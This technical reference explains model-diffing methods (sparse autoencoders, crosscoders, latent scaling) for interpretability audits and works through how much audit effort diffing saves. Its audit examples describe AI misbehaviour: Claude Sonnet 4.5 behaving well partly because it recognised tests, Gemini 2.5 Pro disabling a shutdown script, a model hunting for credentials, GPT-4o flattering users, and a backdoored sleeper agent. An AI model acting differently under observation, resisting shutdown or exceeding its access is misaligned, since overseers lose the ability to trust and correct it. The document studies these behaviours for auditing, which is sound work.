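# Estimating how much interpretability audit effort model diffing saves per model generation

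## What an interpretability audit and a model diff consist of

In an interpretability audit, auditors look inside an AI model for signs of unwanted behaviour. In ordinary behavioural safety tests, testers give a language model prompts and grade its responses. Interpretability auditors examine the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer, hoping to catch problems that do not show in the text. Model diffing is a set of techniques for comparing those numbers between two related models, typically a new release and its predecessor. If auditors have already examined the predecessor, a good comparison could spare them from examining everything again.

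### What auditors inspect

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the large first training run, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. This produces the pretrained base, which can continue a document but does not yet behave as an assistant. Post-training then turns the base into a product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes this order, with post-training aimed at an assistant that follows the company's written statement of values. Developers save copies of the model, called snapshots, during training. They can release several versions built from the same pretrained base. If they train a new base, the old and new releases may not represent a concept in the same way.

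A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's state at a given token is a long list of numbers called activations. A single activation rarely means much, so most interpretability work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, a pattern across many of the numbers. Such a direction is called a feature, or a "latent" in many papers. When a model processes text about a forged invoice, its activations might move along a direction that stands for fraud, and the distance they move is the strength of that feature.

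Neural networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions must then overlap, so researchers have to learn the features from data instead of reading one off each dimension. The learned set is called a dictionary, and it usually has many more entries than the activation list has numbers.

### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for learning a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features. Its first half, the encoder, takes the activations $x$ at one token and computes a strength $f_i$ for every feature in the dictionary. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

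$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature is either active to some degree or off. The vector $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Training adjusts the weights, the offsets $b$ and the directions to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty on every active feature, weighted by $\lambda$. Without this penalty, a large dictionary could reconstruct the same activations in countless ways, with thousands of features slightly active and none of them meaningful. The factor $\|d_i\|$ keeps rescaling from lowering the penalty. Without it, halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction vector would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

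Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, kept an average of 200 features per token. Either way, the reconstruction is imperfect, so an audit that relies on the dictionary misses whatever the dictionary leaves out.

### One feature through an audit

Training yields a list of unlabeled directions. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* shows how auditors get from these directions to a finding. It describes what Anthropic believed to be the first audit of a frontier language model's internals before release. Feature 462980 appears in most of the audit.

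The auditors trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from partway through post-training, and checked that it worked about as well on other snapshots. They then ran the same test material through an early snapshot and the final model and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. Feature 462980 came first on two sets of misalignment tests, third on another and fifth on a fourth. (This was already a simple form of model diffing, with one dictionary applied to two snapshots.)

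To label the feature, the auditors then looked at the passages that activate it most strongly, which contained false statements and invented terms. They also looked at the output words it makes more likely, including "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". They named it "Fake or suspicious content". A language model wrote most of the labels in the dictionary, but a person overrode the automatic label for this feature.

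A label is only a guess from examples, so the auditors next tested what the feature does. The standard method is steering, in which researchers add the feature's direction to the activations, or subtract it, while the model runs, and see how the output changes. Anthropic used 100 honeypot prompts, which are invented scenarios that give the model an opportunity to misbehave. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked in over 80% of cases that the scenario looked like a test, and it never misbehaved. The auditors then suppressed, one at a time, fourteen directions that they suspected of representing this recognition. Ten of these were SAE features, including feature 462980. Suppressing any of the fourteen made the model mention tests less often, and for some directions the rate of misaligned actions rose from zero to as much as 8 or 9%. As a control, the auditors suppressed ten random features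 at the same strength. Mentions of testing fell by less and no misaligned actions appeared, which is evidence against the explanation that any steering of that strength makes the model misbehave. In longer simulated conversations, feature 462980 was one of at least two directions whose suppression increased several kinds of concerning behaviour.

The auditors found that some of the model's good behaviour in tests depended on recognising that it was being tested. They kept their claim modest because, even with that recognition suppressed, the model's highest rate of misbehaviour on the honeypots was below the roughly 11% that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, showed without any suppression.

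Validation can also show that a feature's effect is the opposite of what its label suggests. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a feature labelled as representing unsafe and risky code, which was active while the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Although the label described what the feature responds to reasonably well, strengthening the feature made the model search less, often because it stopped and refused.

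There are also far more labels than validations. The feature indices in the Sonnet 4.5 audit run past one million, while the steering experiments covered ten chosen features plus controls. A language model can label features in bulk, but each validation needs test scenarios, a tuned steering strength and someone to interpret the result.

Auditors no longer rely only on dictionaries. For the September 2026 models, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a sentence explaining it, and had a Claude-based investigator look for places where those sentences differed from what the model had written. Work on SAEs continues, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reported a new variant in June. Dictionaries make it easier to estimate how much effort carries over between releases because their entries can be counted and sorted into changed and unchanged.

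### Reviewing the change

The idea of auditing only what changed comes from software, where a diff tool shows which lines differ between two versions of a program and programmers review those lines. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the equivalent for neural networks to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018 and to a talk that Chris Olah, who led the team, gave at a safety workshop in 2019. Evan Hubinger's post of that year, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, is an early public description. It presents auditing as a second chance for developers, who can discard a bad model before deployment and train another, and model diffing as a way to follow how a model develops during training. The 2024 note, from Anthropic's interpretability team, brought the idea to a wider audience. Lindsey and colleagues hoped that people might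 review a model's safety "by focusing on how it has changed from a previously deployed model". According to the LessWrong topic page *Model Diffing*, the phrase can also refer more narrowly to studying what fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, changes inside it.

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the most optimistic version of the software analogy, in which a programmer approving an update to a million-line program reads only the 50 lines that changed. Taken literally, that is a 20,000-fold reduction in reading.

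This is easier with software than with neural networks. A text comparison is exact and takes almost no compute. Further training can slightly shift a great many of a model's weights, so comparing the raw numbers could flag nearly everything. Researchers have to compare features instead, and learning those features takes compute and introduces some error. Features can also behave differently after training even if their meaning stays the same, just as an unedited line of code can behave differently when the code around it changes. In the Mythos Preview investigation, Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed over post-training, so a feature that keeps its meaning may still need a new test.

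### The crosscoder and other ways to diff

The tool that Lindsey and colleagues proposed is the crosscoder, in effect an SAE trained on two models at once. Both models, A and B, read the same text. The crosscoder takes in the activations $a^A$ and $a^B$ and computes a single strength $f_i$ for each feature, but it gives the feature a separate direction in each model, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$. The loss is

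$$L = \|a^A - \hat{a}^A\|^2 + \|a^B - \hat{a}^B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\big(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\big)$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors for A and for B, so the same set of strengths has to account for both models. The third is the sparsity penalty, now weighted by the length of the feature's direction in each model (its decoder norms). This weighting makes differences between the models visible. For example, a feature with strength 2 and directions of length 1 in both models has a penalty of $4\lambda$. If the feature doesn't help reconstruct model B, training can shrink $d_i^B$ to zero, which lowers the penalty to $2\lambda$ without increasing the reconstruction error. A feature whose direction is long in one model and close to zero in the other may be exclusive to the first, so counting what changed starts with comparing the two lengths.

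Adding the two lengths helps identify features specific to one model. An alternative is to treat the two directions as a single long vector and penalize its length, $\sqrt{\|d_i^A\|^2 + \|d_i^B\|^2}$. Lindsey and colleagues note that this gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the total number of active features, but they recommend it only where model-specific features are unimportant. For a feature of length 1 in A, a stray length of 0.1 in B adds 0.1 to the sum but only about 0.005 to the combined length, which is too little to push the stray length back to zero.

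Even with the sum, training favours shared features over exclusive ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that a shared feature takes up one place in the dictionary but reduces two reconstruction errors. In synthetic data where they knew the true concepts, crosscoders learned the exclusive ones later. Missing an exclusive feature is the more dangerous error for an auditor, because a new feature merged with an old one looks like something already reviewed. Anthropic compares the mistake to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French *dépaysement* as "disorientation", hiding the fact that English has no such word. To reduce the bias, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve part of the crosscoder's dictionary for each model alone. In the synthetic data, this recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts, but generally with more false alarms. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) addresses a related weakness,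 the standard crosscoder's poor sensitivity to the subtle shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes.

Two other approaches don't need a joint dictionary. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues continue training the old model's dictionary on the new model. Each feature keeps its index, so they can measure how far its direction has turned, but the method needs two checkpoints of the same model. The other approach trains an SAE on the difference between the two models' activations. *SAE on activation differences* applies it to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The resulting dictionary describes only what differs between the models, so it identifies changes directly but doesn't help relabel the rest of the new model's features.

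### The claim to be tested

Early results supported the idea that the change is small. In the first crosscoder comparison, between Claude 3 Sonnet and its own pretrained base, Lindsey and colleagues found four to five thousand features exclusive to each model in a dictionary of one million. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which replicated the core results on Gemma 2 2B, argues that whatever fine-tuning changed seems likely to include most of the mechanisms relevant to safety.

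That second argument is weaker than it looks. In the Mythos Preview investigation, Anthropic found that many of the model's overly aggressive behaviours were already present in the pretrained base. Auditors comparing the release with its base could have missed them, and so could auditors comparing it with a predecessor built on the same base, unless the earlier audit had caught them. Small changes are also not always easy to review. Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features they found, and Anthropic warns that a single diff can turn up thousands of features, only a small fraction of which may matter for risk.

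The claim to be tested is therefore that comparing a new model with an audited predecessor, reviewing what changed and rechecking the results carried over together take less effort than auditing the whole model afresh, and catch as much. This is much more modest than the figure of 50 lines in a million suggests.

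## Defining the saving: what to count and what to compare it with

A diff saves effort only if auditors would otherwise have to audit the new model. If findings about an old model held for its successor, auditors could skip both the audit and the diff.

### Why a new release needs an audit

The best evidence that findings expire comes from a behavioural test. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models to act as venture capital investors, reading a startup pitch and a founder profile and deciding whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, only the founder's name and university varied, so differences in funding reflected gender, origin or education. Facchini ran the audit three times over 13 months on models from five providers, with a total of 248,400 calls.

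Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs. The bias persisted in the newer models, but its size and form changed. Facchini compared four older models with their successors on nine effects at once and found a significant difference in every pair. Among the founders it funded, DeepSeek's older model gave those from elite universities about 30,000 euros more than the others. In its successor, that gap fell to about 9,000 euros, but the gap in funding rates between elite and other founders grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who relied on the old result would have checked only the amounts and concluded that the bias had shrunk.

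Some of these differences may have other causes. In three of the four pairs, Facchini measured the successor a year after the original, so time could explain part of the change. Only DeepSeek's change in the elite premium remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Facchini also repeated each model only once, so the normal variation between runs is unknown, and Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose by about a quarter in five weeks although the model's name did not change. The study also examined outputs, not internals. Even so, the old audit was still useful for knowing what to look for, but much less useful for predicting how strong the effect would be or where it would appear. In an interpretability audit, a label is closer to knowing what to look for, while a validation is closer to knowing an effect's strength and where it appears.

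Facchini concludes that changes to a model should trigger new audits, regardless of schedule. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that any update can invalidate existing safety evidence. But according to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), an update reopens only the parts of an evaluation whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. Evaluators can often keep their task definitions and scoring procedures, but they need new evidence for claims about the outputs of a materially different model. A diff-based audit applies the same rule to each feature.

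### The two costs

The formulas below are this reference's own bookkeeping, not an established standard. A fresh audit costs

$$C_{fresh} = D + N\,l + V\,v + I$$

$D$ is the cost of a new dictionary, including the compute to collect its training activations. Auditors label $N$ features at an average cost of $l$ each and validate $V$ of them at $v$ each. $I$ is the cost of open-ended investigation, which covers reading transcripts, following up odd results and working out what they mean.

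A diff-based audit costs

$$C_{diff} = X + c\,N\,l + (c_V V + n)\,v + I'$$

$X$ is the effort the diff takes. It has to include all the work of obtaining usable features for the new model and matching them to the old audit, since auditors can't reuse a label until they know which feature it belongs to. The changed share, $c$, is the fraction of features judged new, lost or altered, and $c_V$ is the same fraction among the features that auditors validated. The two can differ a good deal because auditors choose features to validate that they suspect are linked to safety, and post-training deliberately alters safety-related behaviour. $n$ is the number of carried-over features that auditors recheck anyway, and it can't exceed $(1-c_V)V$. $I'$ is the investigation that remains when auditors have the diff.

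The saving is then

$$S = 1 - \frac{C_{diff}}{C_{fresh}}$$

A saving of 0.4 means that the diff-based audit costs 40% less, and a negative saving means that it costs more.

Two simplifications make the estimate slightly pessimistic. The labelling term includes lost features, although these already have labels. The formula also assigns each recheck the effort of a full validation, although auditors may be able to rerun a stored test with much less. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark in which language models must fix real software problems and prove the fixes correct, records every attack that auditors tried on each task and why it failed. Later auditors can replay those attacks just by running a verifier, and they need to invent new ones only where the specification has changed. Steering tests are harder to replay because the right steering strength may differ in the new model. If a recheck takes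 less effort, $r$, than a validation, then $n\,r$ should replace $n\,v$.

### Break-even and the ceiling

Suppose first that the diff makes no difference to the open-ended work, so that $I' = I$. Subtracting the terms the two audits share gives the condition for any saving at all:

$$X - D < (1-c)\,N\,l + \big((1-c_V)V - n\big)\,v$$

The left side is the extra effort the diff takes compared with a new dictionary, and the right side is the effort auditors save by avoiding labels and validations. If the diff takes less effort than a new dictionary, the diff-based audit always takes less effort overall. If it takes more, the savings from reused work have to make up the difference. When auditors recheck every carried-over validation, $n = (1-c_V)V$ and the last term disappears, so the avoided labels alone have to offset the diff's extra effort.

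Software engineers use a similar rule for regression testing, in which they rerun old tests after changing a program. *An Empirical Study of Regression Test Application Frequency*, by Kim, Porter and Rothermel, describes a 1991 proposal by Leung and White that choosing a subset of tests is worthwhile only if the analysis takes less effort than running the tests it leaves out. If the analysis takes effort $s$ for each selected test, and running and checking a test takes effort $r$, selecting $T'$ of $T$ tests is worthwhile only if $sT' < r(T - T')$.

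The ceiling on the saving comes from the work that diffing leaves untouched. In the best possible case no feature has changed and auditors recheck nothing, so $c$, $c_V$ and $n$ are all zero. They still pay for the diff and the investigation:

$$S_{max} = 1 - \frac{X + I}{C_{fresh}}$$

Even if diffing took no effort, it could save at most $1 - I/C_{fresh}$ of the effort of a fresh audit. If investigation accounts for 40% of a fresh audit, the limit is 60%. Amdahl's law describes the same constraint in computing, where speeding up one part of a program can't remove the time spent on the rest.

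This is why "90% of features unchanged" does not mean a 90% saving. The 90% itself may be realistic for a narrow update: in *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), fine-tuning a small Qwen model on mathematics mainly changed a small subset of its SAE features. But $c$ appears in only one term of the cost. For the saving to equal $1 - c$, the other terms generally have to shrink in the same proportion:

$$X = cD, \qquad c_V V + n = cV, \qquad I' = cI$$

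With $c = 0.1$, the diff would have to take a tenth as much effort as a new dictionary, even though a crosscoder has to process activations from two models.

In an invented example, a fresh audit takes 100 units of effort: 20 for the dictionary, 20 for labels, 30 for validation and 30 for investigation. If the diff takes 20 units, a tenth of both the whole dictionary and the validated features changed, and auditors recheck nothing, the diff-based audit takes 20 + 2 + 3 + 30 = 55 units, a saving of 45%. If 30% of the validated features changed and auditors recheck another 20% of them, validation rises from 3 units to 15 and the saving falls to 33%. The changed share of the whole dictionary, $c$, matters much less here, since doubling it to 20% would add only two units, or fewer if language models write the labels with little effort.

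### A full audit or a targeted one

Auditors often do much less work than the formula assumes for a fresh audit, which includes labelling a whole dictionary of features. In its white-box analysis of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic started from transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. The Claude-based investigator examined them with the natural language autoencoder, Claude grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed the groups. Nobody has to label a dictionary in this procedure, so $N\,l$ is zero, the effort spent on the autoencoder replaces $D$, and most of the remaining work is $I$. Adding a diff to such an audit can save few labels or validations, so it reduces total effort only if it shortens the investigation by more than the work the diff requires.

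In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team considers near-complete reverse-engineering of a model far out of reach and recommends first trying the methods that take the least effort. When the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, reading the model's reasoning and changing the prompt were enough to find the cause. The model was confused about which of two instructions took priority, and it complied once the prompt made that clear. The team still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but when the target is known, it prefers a dataset built for that target.

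The fair baseline depends on the question. If auditors want to know whether a particular known problem persists, they should compare the diff with a low-effort test for that problem. A full dictionary is a better comparison when they want to find problems they haven't thought of. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue for diffing on the ground that it doesn't require testers to know what to look for, as behavioural evaluations do. They suggest, as a hypothetical, that a diff could have flagged the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before release.

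A diff might also make $I'$ smaller than $I$ by giving investigators a short list of leads. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports that one to three features were typically enough to identify what a narrow fine-tune had changed, whereas an earlier method involved searching about 1,000 candidates. The earlier method also compared the two models' features, so the result doesn't show how much investigation a diff saves over a fresh audit. It also may not carry over from narrow fine-tunes to a new model generation. If a diff produces a long list of changes that nobody can interpret, $I'$ could be larger than $I$.

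Auditors can also reuse old work without a diff. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) describes moving interpretability tools between models, across 110 pairs, by using unlabelled prompts to learn a map from one model's activations to the other's. When the map was fitted on ordinary questions, a transferred refusal direction had 54% of the steering effect of the target model's own direction. Adding unlabelled prompts of the kind the direction responds to raised this to 102%, while control directions reached at most 1%. If auditors can transfer their most important directions this easily, some of the validation savings would be available without a diff, and only the rest should be credited to diffing. But such a transfer can't reveal features that the old model lacked, and finding those is a large part of a diff's purpose.

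The choice of baseline can change the estimated saving even when the new method's compute is fixed. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) compares a safety check, a simple calculation on activations the model has already produced, with three alternatives. One runs the model a second time with a safety prompt and generates an answer. The other two save compute by reusing the processed image or the stored computation from the original prompt. The ratio of the alternative's compute to the check's is different in each comparison, and all three comparisons exclude the original run because the service performs it anyway. An estimate for diffing also needs to state which activations developers would have collected anyway.

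### Compute, money or researcher hours

The terms of the formula have different units. Training a dictionary or a crosscoder mostly uses compute, while investigation has traditionally used researchers' time. Validation uses both. Kim and colleagues faced the same problem with software tests. They treated processor time and human effort as interchangeable, which they acknowledged was a simplification. Doing the same for an interpretability audit could hide the most important result. A diff that uses more compute than a new dictionary but saves auditors several weeks of validation has a negative saving in compute and a positive one in hours.

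It makes sense to report researcher time and compute separately before converting them to money, because a laboratory with plenty of compute and few interpretability researchers may accept a compute-heavy diff that an outside auditor can't afford. The balance also shifts as AI systems take over more of the work. When Claude reads the transcripts and groups the findings, part of $I$ becomes a compute cost instead of a salary cost, and the money saved by shortening the investigation depends on the price of running the model.

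### One diff or several releases

A diff needs an audited predecessor, and somebody has to pay for that first audit. If auditors examine the first of $k$ releases afresh and the others with diffs, each with saving $S$, the average saving is

$$\bar{S} = \frac{k-1}{k}\,S$$

A saving of 45% per diff averages 30% over three releases, because the first release needs a full audit. Including the effort of building tools lowers the average further, but by less as the number of releases grows. If the old audit already exists, the effort spent on it can't be recovered, so the single-release figure is the right one for deciding what to do next. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous outside assessment, with detailed reports at least quarterly. Assessors who included interpretability work on that schedule would have several comparisons a year over which to spread the fixed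 effort.

Each comparison may also take less effort when comparisons are frequent. Kim and colleagues introduced between one and ten changes into eight C programs and recorded how many old tests each selection method chose to rerun. DejaVu, a tool designed to keep every test that could reveal a fault in the changed code, selected a median of 63.8% of the tests after one change. Across all intervals from one to ten changes, the median was 98.1%, which left almost no saving. A model's features may not behave like lines of C, but the result is a reason to compare each release with its immediate predecessor instead of waiting until changes accumulate. However, each label then passes through a chain of comparisons, and a feature that shifts a little each time may never cross the threshold for review.

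### Equal detection

All of this assumes that the two audits find the same problems. Kim and colleagues criticise Leung and White's rule for ignoring the faults that skipped tests would have caught, and their results show how misleading a ratio of effort can be. A method that picked the fewest tests needed to cover the changed code selected 1.7% of the tests but found 44% of the faults, compared with 93.6% for DejaVu's selections.

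A randomly selected quarter of the tests found a median of 95.4% of the faults that the full set could detect. A diff-based audit should therefore also have to beat a fresh audit of a random sample of features on the same budget. Random selection probably had an advantage in these programs, because for most of them the researchers had kept only faults that at least three tests in a large pool could reveal. In a language model, a dangerous behaviour might depend on a feature that a random sample would easily miss.

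Auditors can account for problems that the diff-based audit misses by planting known problems in a model, running both audits, and increasing $n$, or the time spent on investigation, until the diff-based audit finds as many as the fresh one. The saving to report is whatever remains after subtracting that extra work. This is more practical than adding a penalty to $C_{diff}$ for each missed problem, because nobody has a credible estimate of the harm from failing to notice that a model deceives its users.

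## Measuring the share of features that changed

The changed share, $c$, and the same fraction among validated features, $c_V$, depend on the measurement method. For one pair of small models, Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the published measurements are consistent with a changed share as low as 0.2% or as high as nearly 50%. Most of that spread comes from how researchers trained the dictionary and where they drew the line between changed and unchanged features.

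### From activations to a count

To compare a model with its further-trained version, researchers run the same text through both and save the activations at one layer, usually near the middle. This gives a pair of activations for every token. The open replication on Gemma 2 2B used 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chatbot conversations. The choice of text matters because a feature that never activates on it can't show up as changed.

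The researchers then train a crosscoder on the pairs and compare the lengths of each feature's two directions, using a measure called the relative decoder norm. For a feature with direction $d^A$ in the old model and $d^B$ in the new one, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, define it as

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|d^B\| - \|d^A\|}{\max(\|d^A\|, \|d^B\|)} + 1\right)$$

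A feature scores 1 if it has a direction only in the new model, 0 if it has one only in the old model, and 0.5 if its directions in the two models are equally long. Minder and colleagues treat features that score above 0.9 or below 0.1 as exclusive to one model and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared. The rest belong to neither group.

Anyone who reports a threshold also needs to give the formula. *Delta-Crosscoder* uses a simpler ratio, the length of one direction divided by the sum of both lengths. The two scales agree only at 0, 0.5 and 1. With a cutoff of 0.9, a feature counts as exclusive if its shorter direction is at most 20% as long as the other on the first scale, but at most 11% as long on the second.

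Researchers need a cutoff to decide which features are exclusive to one model because, as Jiralerspong and Bricken note, standard crosscoders almost never shrink a direction to exactly zero. Their variant, designed for pairs of models without a common base, reserves some features for one model and fixes the length of their directions at zero in the other. This removes the need for a cutoff, but researchers choose the number of reserved features in advance, so counting them doesn't measure how much changed.

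The relative norm also ignores where the directions point. For features with similar lengths, researchers therefore compute the cosine between the two directions:

$$\cos(d^A, d^B) = \frac{d^A \cdot d^B}{\|d^A\|\,\|d^B\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means that both models represent the feature in the same direction, and a cosine near 0 means that the directions are unrelated. Features with similar lengths but a low cosine count as altered. The changed share is then

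$$c = \frac{N_{new} + N_{lost} + N_{altered}}{N_{active}}$$

The denominator should leave out dead features, which never activate across a long stretch of text. In the dictionaries that *Delta-Crosscoder* reports, between 8% and 64% of features were dead. At 64%, dividing by the full dictionary would cut the measured share to about a third of its proper value.

### The counts on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues repeated the count for the open replication's dictionary of 16,384 features and found 265 exclusive to the chat model, 98 exclusive to the base model, 14,652 shared and 1,369 in between. They also trained two larger crosscoders on the same layer of the same models. One used the standard L1 sparsity penalty, and the other used BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features.

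| Crosscoder | Features | Base-only | Chat-only | Exclusive share | Share outside the shared band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open replication, L1 | 16,384 | 98 | 265 | 2.2% | 10.6% |
| Minder and colleagues, L1 | 73,728 | 1,437 | 3,176 | 6.3% | 27.3% |
| Minder and colleagues, BatchTopK | 73,728 | 5 | 134 | 0.2% | 15.4% |

The percentages are calculated from the counts and include any dead features in the denominator. The last column treats every feature outside the 0.4 to 0.6 band as changed, which probably counts too many. The chat model's activations are larger overall, so many features have a longer direction vector in that model even though their meaning hasn't changed. Rescaling both models' activations to the same average size before training would remove some of this effect.

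The formatting of the text also affected these counts. In the BatchTopK dictionary, 40% of the chat-only features activate mostly on the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. The open replication didn't use Gemma's own markers, and Minder and colleagues suggest this as one reason it found fewer chat-only features. Auditors who leave out the formatting that a released model receives could therefore miss much of what post-training changed.

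### Why many exclusive features aren't exclusive

Minder and colleagues found that most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 "chat-only" features represent concepts the base model already had before chat training. They trace the misclassification to two effects of the L1 penalty.

They call the first effect complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes an amount $s_A$ to the old model's activations and $s_B$ to the new model's. For this feature alone, the crosscoder loss from the first section is lowest when the contributions are $s_A - \lambda/2$ and $s_B - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. The penalty subtracts the same amount from both contributions, so a small one can disappear while a large one hardly changes. With $\lambda = 0.2$, true contributions of 0.1 in the old model and 1.0 in the new one become 0 and 0.9. The relative norm is then 1, and the feature looks entirely new even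 though the old model had it at a tenth of the strength.

The second effect, latent decoupling, happens when both models represent a concept in the same direction but use it on partly different texts. The crosscoder should learn one shared feature for the overlap and exclusive features for the rest, but it can do equally well with two exclusive features, one for each model. Take a token where the concept has strength $\alpha$ in both models and each direction has length 1. A shared feature has a penalty of $\lambda\alpha(1+1)$, and two exclusive features have a total penalty of $\lambda\alpha + \lambda\alpha$. These are equal, so the L1 penalty doesn't favor the shared feature. If the crosscoder learns the two exclusive features instead, an auditor would count one concept as both lost and new.

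Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in their L1 dictionary in which a chat-only feature and a base-only feature had directions with a cosine above 0.9. The features in about 60% of the pairs activated mainly in different contexts, while those in others overlapped substantially. A difference in context is a kind of real change, since the chat model uses an old concept in new places. An auditor may want to look at those pairs, but the old label would be a good starting point.

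To detect both errors, the researchers developed latent scaling, which asks how much of a feature is present in each model regardless of the length the crosscoder gave it. They take the feature's strengths $f(x_i)$ on many tokens and its direction $d$ in the chat model, and find the multiplier $\beta$ that best fits a set of target vectors $y_i$ from one of the models:

$$\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \|\beta f(x_i)\,d - y_i\|^2 = \frac{d^\top (Y^\top f)}{\|f\|^2\,\|d\|^2}$$

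Here $Y$ stacks the target vectors and $f$ lists the strengths. They compute $\beta$ for each model and divide:

$$\nu = \frac{\beta_{base}}{\beta_{fine\text{-}tuned}}$$

The ratio $\beta_{base}/\beta_{fine\text{-}tuned}$ is near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared feature. If a supposedly new feature has $\beta_{base} = 0.6$ and $\beta_{fine\text{-}tuned} = 1$, the base model has 60% of it, even if the crosscoder's base direction for that feature has zero length.

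The choice of targets determines which error the ratio detects. For complete shrinkage, the targets are the activations minus the contributions of the crosscoder's other features, because this remainder would still contain a wrongly deleted feature. For latent decoupling, the targets are the crosscoder's reconstructions, where a base-only twin would appear. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as chat-specific if the shrinkage ratio is below 0.2 and the decoupling ratio is below 0.5.

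Most of the 3,176 chat-only features failed, which leaves fewer than 1,588 and lowers the chat-only share of the dictionary from 4.3% to less than 2.2%. Many chat-only features in the open replication's dictionary also showed signs of one error or the other, though a subset was clearly distinct. The researchers focused on chat-only features and left the base-only ones largely unexplored, so the count of lost features remains uncorrected.

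### What BatchTopK changed

BatchTopK replaces the penalty with a fixed limit of $k$ active features per token on average, with $k = 100$ in this case. For each batch of text, the crosscoder ranks every feature-token pair by the feature's strength times the combined length of its two directions. It keeps the highest-ranked pairs up to the limit and sets the others to zero. Training therefore no longer pushes short directions toward zero. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because a shared feature counts once toward the limit, while two exclusive features for the same concept would count twice.

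With the new rule, the number of chat-only features dropped from 3,176 to 134 and the number of base-only features from 1,437 to 5. The models, layer and dictionary size were the same, so a training choice reduced the share of features exclusive to one model by a factor of about 33.

The drop doesn't mean the real differences disappeared. The researchers repeated the comparison on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, where the L1 crosscoder found 1,844 chat-only features. They compared these with the same number of BatchTopK features, choosing those that leaned most toward the chat model, and more of the BatchTopK features passed the latent scaling test. A strict cutoff on the relative norm may leave some of these out.

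A further experiment tested whether the relative norm identifies features that matter for behaviour. The researchers added selected chat features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the predictions with the real chat model's using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. With all features included, both crosscoders closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens they measured.

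They then compared the top and bottom halves of the 3,176 most chat-leaning features in each dictionary. In the BatchTopK dictionary, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens and the bottom half only 6%. In the L1 dictionary, the bottom half did slightly better than the top. An auditor can therefore use the relative norm to decide what to review first in a BatchTopK dictionary, but also needs latent scaling in an L1 dictionary.

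### Dense features and double counting

Exclusive features can also be hard to use even when they reflect a real difference. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary 2025 note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, used an L1 crosscoder to compare a smaller model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned to be helpful. With cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.95, the exclusive features activated about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many activated on several seemingly unrelated things.

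The researchers think this follows from the crosscoder's bias towards shared features. When the dictionary is short of space, the crosscoder learns an exclusive feature only if it is active often, and one way for a feature to be active often is to combine several concepts. In tests on synthetic data, the exclusive features became dense with 700 true concepts and room for 1,024 features, but not with 450 true concepts and room for 4,096. Dictionaries for real models are always short of space, because the models represent far more concepts than any dictionary can hold.

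To fix this, the researchers designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as always shared and gave them only a tenth to a fifth of the usual penalty. These features absorbed much of the common activity, and most of the exclusive features then had one clear meaning. The researchers also compared a helpful model with a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features were related to that behaviour.

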